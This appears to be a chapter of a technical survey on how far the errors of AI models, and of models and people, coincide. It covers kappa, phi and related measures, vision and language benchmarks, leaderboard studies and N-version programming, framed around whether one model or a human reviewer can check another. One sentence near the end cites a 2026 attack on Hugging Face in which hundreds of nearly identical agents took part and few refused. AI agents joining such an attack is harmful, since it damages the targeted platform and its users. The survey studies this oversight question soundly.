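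Hard predictions are also the only choice when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities. For questions without answer options, Goel and colleagues recommend a version that uses hard predictions and sets expected agreement to only $0.8 \times 0.7$, because two models would almost never invent the same wrong answer independently. By that formula, A and B would score 0.37.

### Correlation beneath the right-or-wrong record

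Phi can reach 1 only if two models have equal error rates, and for A and B the maximum is 0.76. In *Measuring Dependence between Events*, Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) argue that phi therefore measures how close two events are to being identical, and often understates how strongly they are related. In their example from the 1892–93 smallpox epidemic in Leicester, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. The unvaccinated patients were about 12 times as likely to die, but phi is only 0.23.

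One remedy is to divide phi by the highest value it could have reached. Statisticians call this ratio Cole's coefficient, and for A and B it is $0.44/0.76 = 0.57$. Dividing kappa by its own maximum gives the same figure.

Another remedy is the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each model has a hidden score for each question, which we can think of as how hard the question is for that model. The model gets the question wrong if the score is above a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two models' hidden scores, assuming they follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve).

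The thresholds come from the error rates. A misses 20% of the questions, so its threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the average, and B's is 0.52. A program then finds the correlation at which both scores would be above their thresholds on 14% of the questions, which is about 0.68. In the smallpox data, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.61. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same procedure for pairs of questions instead of pairs of models.

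The tetrachoric correlation is useful when the same questions are hard for two models but the models have very different error rates. In the earlier example, where one model misses 5% of the questions and the other misses those and many more, the tetrachoric correlation is 1, while phi is 0.28.

The weakness of the tetrachoric correlation is that it assumes a bell-shaped distribution for scores that nobody can observe. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, applied it to 20 models' yes-or-no judgements about whether they could answer a question. On some mathematics and coding benchmarks, no set of scores with that distribution could have produced all the correlations between models at once. Moran and Whiting took this as a sign that the assumption was wrong there and treated their results for those subjects as exploratory.

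Researchers can calculate hidden scores from a model's internal activity instead of guessing at them. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) did this for image-recognition networks in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. For each pair of categories, such as cats and dogs, they found the direction in a network's activity that best separates the two. They then measured how far each image lay along that direction in two networks and correlated the two sets of measurements. This works even if neither network makes any errors, but researchers must be able to inspect the activity of both.

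| Measure | A and B | If errors were independent | What it is for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.78 | 0.62 | How often the models are both right or both wrong | How much of this their accuracy explains |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.42 | 0 | Whether they miss the same questions more than chance predicts | Which wrong answers they give |
| Error correlation (phi) | 0.44 | 0 | Calculating the joint error rate from two error rates | Which wrong answers they give |
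| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 33% | Whether shared errors show up as disagreements | How often both are wrong |
| CAPA, hard predictions | 0.34 | 0 | Whether they give the same answers more than chance predicts | Whether they share questions missed or wrong options chosen |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.68 | 0 | Whether they find the same questions hard, despite different error rates | Which wrong answers they give |

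The tetrachoric correlation can't replace phi in the formula for the joint error rate, because it would give 18% for A and B instead of 14%. An operator who wants to know how well B checks A needs two simpler figures: the joint error rate of 14% and the 8.4% of questions on which both give the same wrong answer. The other measures are better for comparing pairs of models with different accuracies, though they all also rise when some questions are hard for every model.

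### The limits of kappa

A kappa of 0.42 is easier to interpret if we know how high it could have been. If the error rates differ by $d$, the models must disagree on at least a share $d$ of the questions, so

$$\kappa_{\max} = 1 - \frac{d}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For A and B this is $1 - 0.10/0.38 = 0.74$. The lowest possible value, which they would reach if they shared no errors, is −0.32. The range narrows as the models become more accurate, even if the gap between them stays at ten percentage points:

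| Error rates | Lowest possible kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | −0.98 | 0.80 |
| 20% and 30% | −0.32 | 0.74 |
| 5% and 15% | −0.08 | 0.46 |
| 1% and 11% | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0% and 10% | 0 | 0 |

Kappa is 0 if only one of the two models makes errors, and undefined if neither does. If their error rates are equal, kappa can reach 1, but its lower limit moves towards zero as the models improve. When each has an error rate of 1%, the lower limit is −0.01, so kappa can hardly show that two very accurate models share fewer errors than expected by chance.

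These limits can distort comparisons. A kappa of 0.15 means complete overlap between models with error rates of 1% and 11%, but would mean only a weak relationship between A and B. For comparing many models with people, Klein and colleagues recommend a test hard enough that people are right half the time. Kappa then equals the share of results that a model would have to copy from people, whatever the model's accuracy.

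### How many errors a measurement needs

Kappa from a single test is also uncertain, because another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a different figure. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate kappa, keeping the two models' results on each question together. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values form the confidence interval.

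For A and B, this interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.48. If both models made only a tenth as many errors on the same 1,000 questions (20 and 30, with 14 in common), kappa would be 0.55, but the interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.72. The agreement rate when both are wrong would be even less certain. Its margin would grow from about 8 percentage points either way with 140 shared errors to about 26 with 14.

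A small number of errors can also bias kappa downwards, because some bootstrap samples will contain no errors from one of the models. Kappa for those samples is 0, however similar the models are.

Klein and colleagues used their method to re-examine a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people on distorted images. They concluded that people's errors probably do resemble one another's more than models' errors resemble people's. But every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking, so the order of models with similar scores was not stable. The broad ranking was fairly stable. When they recalculated it from resampled data, its average rank correlation with the original (Kendall's tau) was 0.88, which means that about 94% of model pairs kept their order.

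The intervals account for chance, but not for unequal accuracies. In that study, people's accuracies were closer to each other than to the models', so kappa could reach higher values between two people than between a person and a model. This may explain some of the gap.

Klein and colleagues also looked at Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models by how closely they resemble the brain. On the part that measures error consistency with people, one model was clearly first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. The intervals for these scores are rougher, because the benchmark doesn't store individual answers and the researchers had to estimate the models' accuracies.

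In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials (images or questions). That is roughly the size of the difference between people and machines that the earlier study had found. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers to:

- collect at least 1,000 trials from each person or model
- aim for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%
- report confidence intervals, and for a ranking also how stable the order is.

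Leading language models now score above 90% on many benchmarks, so researchers who want to compare their errors need harder questions or far more of them. A model with an error rate of 1% would need to answer 20,000 questions to make as many errors as A makes in 1,000.

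## Whether models and people make the same mistakes

People often check AI models' answers, so it matters how much their errors overlap with the models' errors. Researchers have studied this mostly with images, because they can ask a person and a model what the same image shows. They usually measure the overlap with error consistency (kappa), which is agreement beyond chance.

### The first comparisons

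In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. People and networks both get about 96% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare, so the researchers mainly used altered images. These were 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes, and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories.

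On the images with conflicting textures, kappa averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Another network, CORnet-S, imitated the brain's visual system and was supposed to be the best model of it at the time. Its kappa was also 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

The networks and people made different mistakes mainly because people relied on shape and the networks relied on texture. Some versions of the network had trained on images that made texture a poor guide. As their reliance on shape rose from about 21% to 81%, their kappa with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20.

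The kappa of 0.07 makes the overlap look smaller than it was. ResNet-50 named the right shape in 18% of these images, and people in about 78%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa can't go above about 0.12, so 0.07 is more than half the maximum. The gap in accuracy is better evidence than the low kappa that people and networks processed these images differently.

### What larger training sets changed

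*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 90 people, 52 models and 17 sets of altered images. Some of the newer models were trained on hundreds of millions of images.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |
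| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |

CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, made the most human-like errors of all the models. Noisy Student was the most accurate by a wide margin, but its errors were less human-like than those of the much weaker ResNet-50. Still, across all 52 models, those trained on more data tended to make more human-like errors.

The results also depended on the type of image. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting textures), people were still more accurate than the models, and the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. On the other 12 sets, where models had overtaken people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

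### Recent vision models

By 2025, the best models could match people even on images unlike anything in their training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. It compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers. On three of the distortions the best model did far better than the best person, and on the other three they were about equal.

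Kappa between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in 2021. Models had become much more accurate, but their errors were not noticeably more human-like. This supports a weaker claim than that of Li and colleagues, who describe the best models' vision as superhuman and therefore "less human-like".

Blurring images can make a model's errors more human-like. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the 2021 test images before giving them to a large version of CLIP. Kappa between the model and people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the human average. Random extra errors would have lowered kappa, so the blur must have caused errors on images that people also found hard.

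Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because people can't take in fine detail in a fifth of a second. When they filtered the images according to measurements of human sensitivity to detail at that speed, they got almost the same kappa. They also calculated that the highest possible kappa on this benchmark is 0.67, for a model with 67% accuracy. As accuracy approaches 100%, the maximum falls to zero, because the model makes too few errors to share.

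Some recent general-purpose models do share human errors about as much as people share each other's. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 study. The average kappa between two people was 0.49. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four reached that level:

| Model | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.59 |
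| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.49 |
| *Average person* | 72% | 0.49 |

A score above 0.49 doesn't make a model's errors more human than a person's, because individuals differ a lot, and the most typical of the ten observers had a kappa of 0.62 with the other nine. The figures are also uncertain because there were only 80 images, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes 0.49. Newer models were not always closer to people. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its kappa was only 0.33. The result may not hold for other images, because silhouettes are one of the five types on which accurate models already made more human-like errors in 2021.

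### How long people look

How human-like a model's errors appear depends on the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* put 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 models. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and read the question either before or after seeing it. Agreement between one person's results and the majority answer of the others, measured by kappa, was 0.37 when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and 0.63 when they read the question first and had unlimited time. The highest agreement between any model and people in any of the four conditions was about 0.4, which is well below 0.63 but close to the agreement among people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds.

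Most of the 14 models that read the image and the question together made errors most like those of people who took their time. For nine of the 14, this resemblance was stronger than their accuracy and the difficulty of the questions would explain. Six simpler models, which process the image before they receive the question, mostly resembled people who had only glimpsed it. Asking models to answer as if they had seen the image for 80 milliseconds changed many of their answers, but did not make them more like the answers of people who really had.

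The older experiments describe errors people make in rapid recognition. This matters for safety because reviewers usually have more than a fifth of a second, and they might not make the same errors with time to look again.

*HumanVQA* also identified questions on which people and models could have corrected each other. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people missed even with unlimited time. For the 11 strongest models, about three quarters of these came from three benchmarks that made up 30% of the test. Many of these questions involved small details in large images, and participants couldn't zoom in. Of the 518 questions that people answered correctly with unlimited time, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models.

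### Language tasks

Fewer studies compare people and language models question by question, and the evidence below doesn't include a kappa, but it suggests that they share some reasoning mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in problems about everyday cause and effect. People and models both correctly completed a problem in which soup gets warmer, but did badly when the soup was on the table and the right answer was "colder". The pattern was similar across the language models in the study.

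People and models may also choose similar wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared how often students chose each wrong option in multiple-choice questions with the probability that language models gave it. The correlation was moderate, and about as high for small models as for large ones. This similarity would matter for human review even if kappa were low, because a reviewer who had the same wrong answer in mind as the model would not correct it.

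*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted mistakes on 56 reasoning tasks into categories, such as picking the wrong attribute. The models' errors were spread across these categories in proportions similar to people's, although order effects were weaker and less consistent than in people. This is weaker evidence of overlap than a comparison of individual questions would give, because models and people can make the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions but on different questions.

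### What human-like errors are worth

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that society has long guarded against human error. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so the surgeon operates on the correct one. They reason that these safeguards would also work on AI if it made human-like mistakes. They see two directions for research: making language models fail more like people, or building new safeguards for the ways models fail now.

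They also describe language models' mistakes as spread fairly evenly over all subjects. That is too sweeping, since some models are clearly weaker on some topics, but their main argument depends only on people being able to anticipate human-like mistakes better than strange ones.

The opposing argument is that reviewers are worst at catching the mistakes they would make themselves. If a model misreads an ambiguous contract the same way the reviewing lawyer does, the lawyer will approve the model's answer. A strange mistake, such as a contract date in the wrong century, is easier to spot.

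Both arguments can be right, because they concern different safeguards. The mark on the limb protects the patient even if the surgeon would never have noticed the mistake, because someone foresaw the confusion and added a check that doesn't rely on the surgeon's judgement. A reviewer who only reads the model's answers has no such check.

An invented example shows when each argument holds. Two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The first makes human-like errors, with 80 of them on the 200 questions that people find hardest. The second spreads its errors evenly, so 20 are on those questions. A reviewer knows the answers to half of the hard questions and 95% of the rest, while a specialist knows 95% of both. Each catches an error whenever they know the answer.

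| Who checks what | Errors caught, human-like model | Errors caught, other model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks all 1,000 answers | 59 | 86 |
| Reviewer checks only the 200 hard questions | 40 | 10 |
| Specialist checks only the 200 hard questions | 76 | 19 |

Human-like errors are a disadvantage if the reviewer can check every answer, but an advantage if there is time to check only a fifth of them, because people know where to look. A specialist makes the advantage larger. The example assumes that the operator can tell which questions people find hard and that the model fails on those questions. Park and colleagues found that how hard people find an exam problem only weakly predicts whether newer models get it wrong.

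### Measuring the overlap in a particular use

To find out which argument applies, an operator needs the correct answers to a set of cases, the model's answers, and the answers reviewers give on their own. The share of the model's errors that reviewers also make indicates how much a full review would miss. If the operator plans to check only some cases, the share of the model's errors that fall in those cases shows how well the selection targets them.

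*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit of whether doctors and the language models they work with make errors on the same cases. It notes that current reporting standards for medical AI don't seem to require this information. Doctors and models may have different weaknesses but still both get ambiguous or unusual cases wrong. In breast screening, for example, growths that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. The paper has no measurements of its own.

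*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured how much the errors of people and AI models overlap when they try to tell real images from AI-generated ones, a task courts may soon face with images offered as evidence. Across 999 images, the error correlation between people and each of four models was 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between the models. These figures leave out "unsure" answers, so they may not describe the hardest images well.

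Suppose a person and a model each misjudge 20% of such images. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the person would also misjudge 44% of the images the model gets wrong, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. A second model with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 with the first model's, would misjudge 80% of them. For this task, a person is therefore a much better check on the model than another model of similar accuracy, although the person's errors are not independent of the model's.

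These calculations assume that the person decides without seeing the model's answer, but reviewers usually see it first. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks, along with AI judgements on the same items. People and models made different enough mistakes that combining their judgements could have helped considerably. But with the kinds of AI assistance the researchers tried, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Methods that merged human and AI judgements did little better on average than whichever of the two was more accurate.

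Even if people and a model rarely make the same mistakes when working separately, a reviewer who sees the model's answer may not catch its mistakes. An operator should also test reviewers while they can see the model's answers, and count how many of its errors they correct. If they correct far fewer than their unaided answers would predict, having them answer before they see the model's answer may help more than choosing a model whose errors are less like people's.

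## How often different language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies give the same wrong answers much more often than they would by chance. The largest studies of this use public leaderboards, where hundreds of models have answered the same questions.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues took their data from two leaderboards. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran one for downloadable models, many of which are adapted versions of other models on the list. Stanford University's leaderboard, HELM, also covers models that companies do not release for download. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two models gave the same answer on questions both got wrong.

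| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Answer options | mostly ten | four |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33% |
| Pairs that agree more than chance predicts | 100% | 97.5% |

The difference between 42% and 60% comes mostly from the number of options. If we correct for chance as kappa does, the figures are 34% and 40%.

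A few pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Separately trained models would hardly ever match so closely, so one may be built on the other, or the leaderboard may have recorded the same answers twice.

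### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to its agreement, with the other features held constant. On Hugging Face, an average pair from different companies, with different architectures, agreed on 40% of shared errors. On HELM, where the researchers had no consistent data on architecture, an average pair from different companies agreed on 60%. The table shows changes from these figures in percentage points. Its last two rows combine the regression's accuracy terms for models one standard deviation above or below the average.

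| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Both less accurate than average | −0.4 | −8.3 |

On HELM, how often two models made the same mistake depended much more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two accurate models from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed, and two inaccurate ones on about 52%. On Hugging Face, the effects of accuracy and company were closer in size, and models with similar numbers of parameters also agreed more. Together, these features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. In the résumé ratings, sharing a company made no clear difference, but the errors of accurate models were again more strongly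 correlated.

The result for accuracy looks weaker if we count matching wrong answers as a share of the questions that *either* model missed. On Hugging Face, the regression gives a share of about 26% for two accurate models and for two weak ones. But weak models miss more of the same questions by chance, so accurate models with the same share still overlap more than we would expect from their error rates. On HELM, the shares were 32% for two accurate models and 23% for two weak ones.

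### Whether better models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its band. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend held in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which have at most 250 questions each.

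This confirmation is only partly independent, because both studies used answers to the same questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Goel and colleagues also compared strong models with weak ones, most of them released in 2023 or 2024, and did not follow successive generations. Their title, *Great Models Think Alike*, describes the result more accurately than their statement that models' mistakes are becoming more similar.

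Some of the trend could come from CAPA itself, because CAPA is higher for models that choose the same answers with more confidence, and better models may be more confident. This can't be the whole explanation, because similarity also rose when Goel and colleagues used only the chosen answers and when they used error consistency. It did not rise on a measure that compares probabilities without adjusting for accuracy.

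### Newer models

Choosing a second model from another company did little to reduce error correlation in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), which tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation averaged 0.40 for two models from the same family and 0.38 for two from different families. If each model had an error rate of 15%, the second would miss about 49% of the questions the first got wrong if they were from the same family and 47% if they were from different families, compared with 15% if errors were independent. The gap was larger on a mixture of easier benchmarks, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. The MMLU-Pro figures come from only 200 questions.

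Gorbett and colleagues found a larger reduction in correlation but almost no reduction in joint errors. In their true-or-false tests, one type of classifier had an error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements that both classifiers in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The classifiers' own error rates varied so much that the joint error rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

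Leading models are also weak in similar areas of science. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDE, a benchmark of 1,125 questions grouped into research scenarios, such as planning how to make a molecule. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between scores across scenarios was above 0.8 for any two of GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

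Song and colleagues also report that all four models made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials. Similar scores alone wouldn't show this overlap. Even if each model missed 40% of these questions, independent errors would make all four wrong on only about half a question out of 22, on average. Song and colleagues picked this case as an example, so other scenarios may show less overlap.

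The highest figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This figure describes whole groups of failing models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% for pairs on HELM. If 87% of the failing models chose one wrong option and the rest chose another, two of them picked at random would match about 77% of the time. Chance also raises the figure more when few models fail. If only two fail and each picks at random among three wrong options, the most popular wrong option gets 67% of their answers on average.

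The models often failed on different questions, but when they failed on the same one, their wrong answers tended to match. All 15 models answered 95 questions correctly, and all 15 missed only five. On the other 205 questions, some models were right and others were wrong, partly because their accuracies ranged from 58% to 91%.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they took as a sign that capability matters more than the provider. But Opus and Gemini scored 87% and 91%, so both were right, and so agreed, on at least 77% of the questions. Because the grouping counts these shared correct answers, it is weak evidence about shared mistakes.

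One small result goes against the capability trend. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family with three Claude models on GPQA's science questions. The two smaller Claude models gave the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than their preferences for particular answer letters would explain. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, showed no clear excess. The test was exploratory, and the lack of a clear excess for Opus doesn't show that its errors were independent.

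### Tasks without answer options

Models also fail on the same problems when they have to write the answer themselves. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and their average error correlation was 0.53. All 67 models missed the same 17 problems (5.2%). Chen also tested models on a set of programming tasks, marked by running the code, and every model failed the same 7.9% of the tasks. These figures don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers, and a faulty answer key or marking program would also make every model appear to fail a problem.

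Reported correlations are even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data hardly changed the models' average correlation.

Forecasting errors can be strongly correlated even if the forecasters have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out to be yes. Their forecasts scatter independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If we define error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), both err downwards whenever the answer is yes and upwards whenever it is no. The correlation between their errors is

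$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.86$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. A correlation near 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that models share mistaken beliefs, unless people who forecast the same questions have a clearly lower one.

Agents are harder to compare because two agents on the same task may soon face different situations. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, few of which refused to take part. Those agents were nearly identical, so the attack shows how copies of a model can fail together but not how often different models do. Tieman and Markou suspect that shared tendencies could grow stronger among agents because one model's output becomes another's input, but they have not yet tested this.

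### What could cause the overlap

The most common explanation for shared mistakes is similar training data. If a false claim appears on many websites, every model that learns from those sites may repeat it. Song and colleagues suggest this cause for the SDE results but did not test it. The best controlled evidence comes from experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, in which sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Those systems were much simpler than today's leading language models, whose developers seldom reveal enough about their training data for outsiders to repeat the experiment.

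Models may also share mistakes because developers often train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to reduce this effect, but a developer can train on a competitor's outputs.

Tieman and Markou found indirect support for a common origin. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a program could compress two models' answers together, since texts with similar patterns compress better as a pair. They then removed the similarity that the answers' length and characters would explain.

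Models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22 after Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and −0.11 to −0.13 when they used better measures of meaning. Common data or distillation would produce this modest link, but similar post-training could too.

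Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models that had been through post-training than among those that had not. In one comparison, CAPA between a Falcon model and a Llama model was 0.04 before instruction training and 0.17 after. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because the developers used similar instruction data. But post-training can also make models more confident, which could raise CAPA without any new shared mistakes.

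Goel and colleagues also tested the effect of architecture, using Falcon Mamba, which processes text differently from the transformer design behind most language models. After instruction training, its CAPA with the Llama model was only 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the Falcon transformer. They concluded that architecture probably matters less than training, because Mamba was still more similar to its Falcon relative (0.11) than to Llama. The low figure with Llama could equally mean that a different architecture reduces shared errors. One unusual model isn't enough to decide, especially as the two Falcon models may also differ in accuracy.

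The questions can also lead models to the same mistake. A wrong option may tempt anyone with partial knowledge, and Kim and colleagues note that accurate models may choose wrong answers that are close to the right one. In the Colombian test, when the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", models often chose a specific, plausible option instead. Language models also tend to choose the same wrong options as students, which suggests that some options would attract most test-takers, whatever their training. Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explained their trend and found only slightly more similarity on the hardest ones.

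Other shared errors come from faults in the test. Of the ten hardest Colombian questions, two depended on a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

Faulty answer keys can make more capable models appear to share mistakes more often. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions, and all models give the correct answer to those 30. Suppose also that when two models both get a question truly wrong, they give the same wrong answer 40% of the time, however accurate they are.

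| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both truly get wrong | 300 | 20 |
| Matching answers on these | 120 | 8 |
| Correct answers marked wrong for both | 30 | 30 |
| Measured agreement when both are wrong | 150 of 330 (45%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |

The strong models appear to share far more mistakes, but only because they make so few real ones that correct answers marked wrong make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Evaluators can check for this by asking experts to re-mark the questions on which several accurate models give the same "wrong" answer.

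## Shared difficulty and shared causes

Two models can miss many of the same questions even if they have nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program.

### One program, many teams

In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and a colleague proposed in the 1970s, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions at once and acts on the majority's output. Some engineers used two versions, so that each could check the other. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

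Supporters of this method assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, so a majority of the versions would almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

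The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities.

Some students made the same mistakes. For example, more than one student's check for whether three points lay on a straight line covered only one of the two possible arrangements. One of these programs failed 231 times as a result. Another failed only 37 times, but always on inputs where the first failed too.

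### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three former students argued that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. In their own six-version experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* also reports few shared faults. Only seven of the 61 distinct faults in its 20 programs were similar across versions, and proper testing would easily have caught most of those. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

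Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered critics by arguing against counting faults, because a vote compares outputs. In their experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs had caused both to fail on the same input. A few shared faults can also do a lot of damage if many versions contain them. One fault in the 20-program experiment affected as many as 14 programs.

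Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their critics had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had tested this and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson clearly had the better evidence on this point. In their data, a majority vote of three programs still failed on average about 17 times less often than a single program, and they never concluded that N-version programming was useless.

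One of the critics, Mark Joseph, also objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing versions produce the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job. Which of them is right depends on whether the system can safely stop when its programs disagree, as a railway can but an aircraft in flight can't.

### AI agents repeat the experiment

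Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Using different programming languages often made no difference to which inputs programs failed on. Of the 146 pairs in which the two programs were in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 had programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

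Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions for a launch, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This mistake may be easy for anyone to make, or the models may all have learned it from the same code. A record of which programs failed on which inputs isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

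### How difficulty alone makes failures coincide

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why joint failures should be expected even from teams that never influence each other. They considered every program that teams might write from a specification. The difficulty of an input $x$, written $\theta(x)$ (theta), is the share of these programs that fail on it. A randomly chosen program then fails on a random input with probability $E[\theta]$, the average difficulty.

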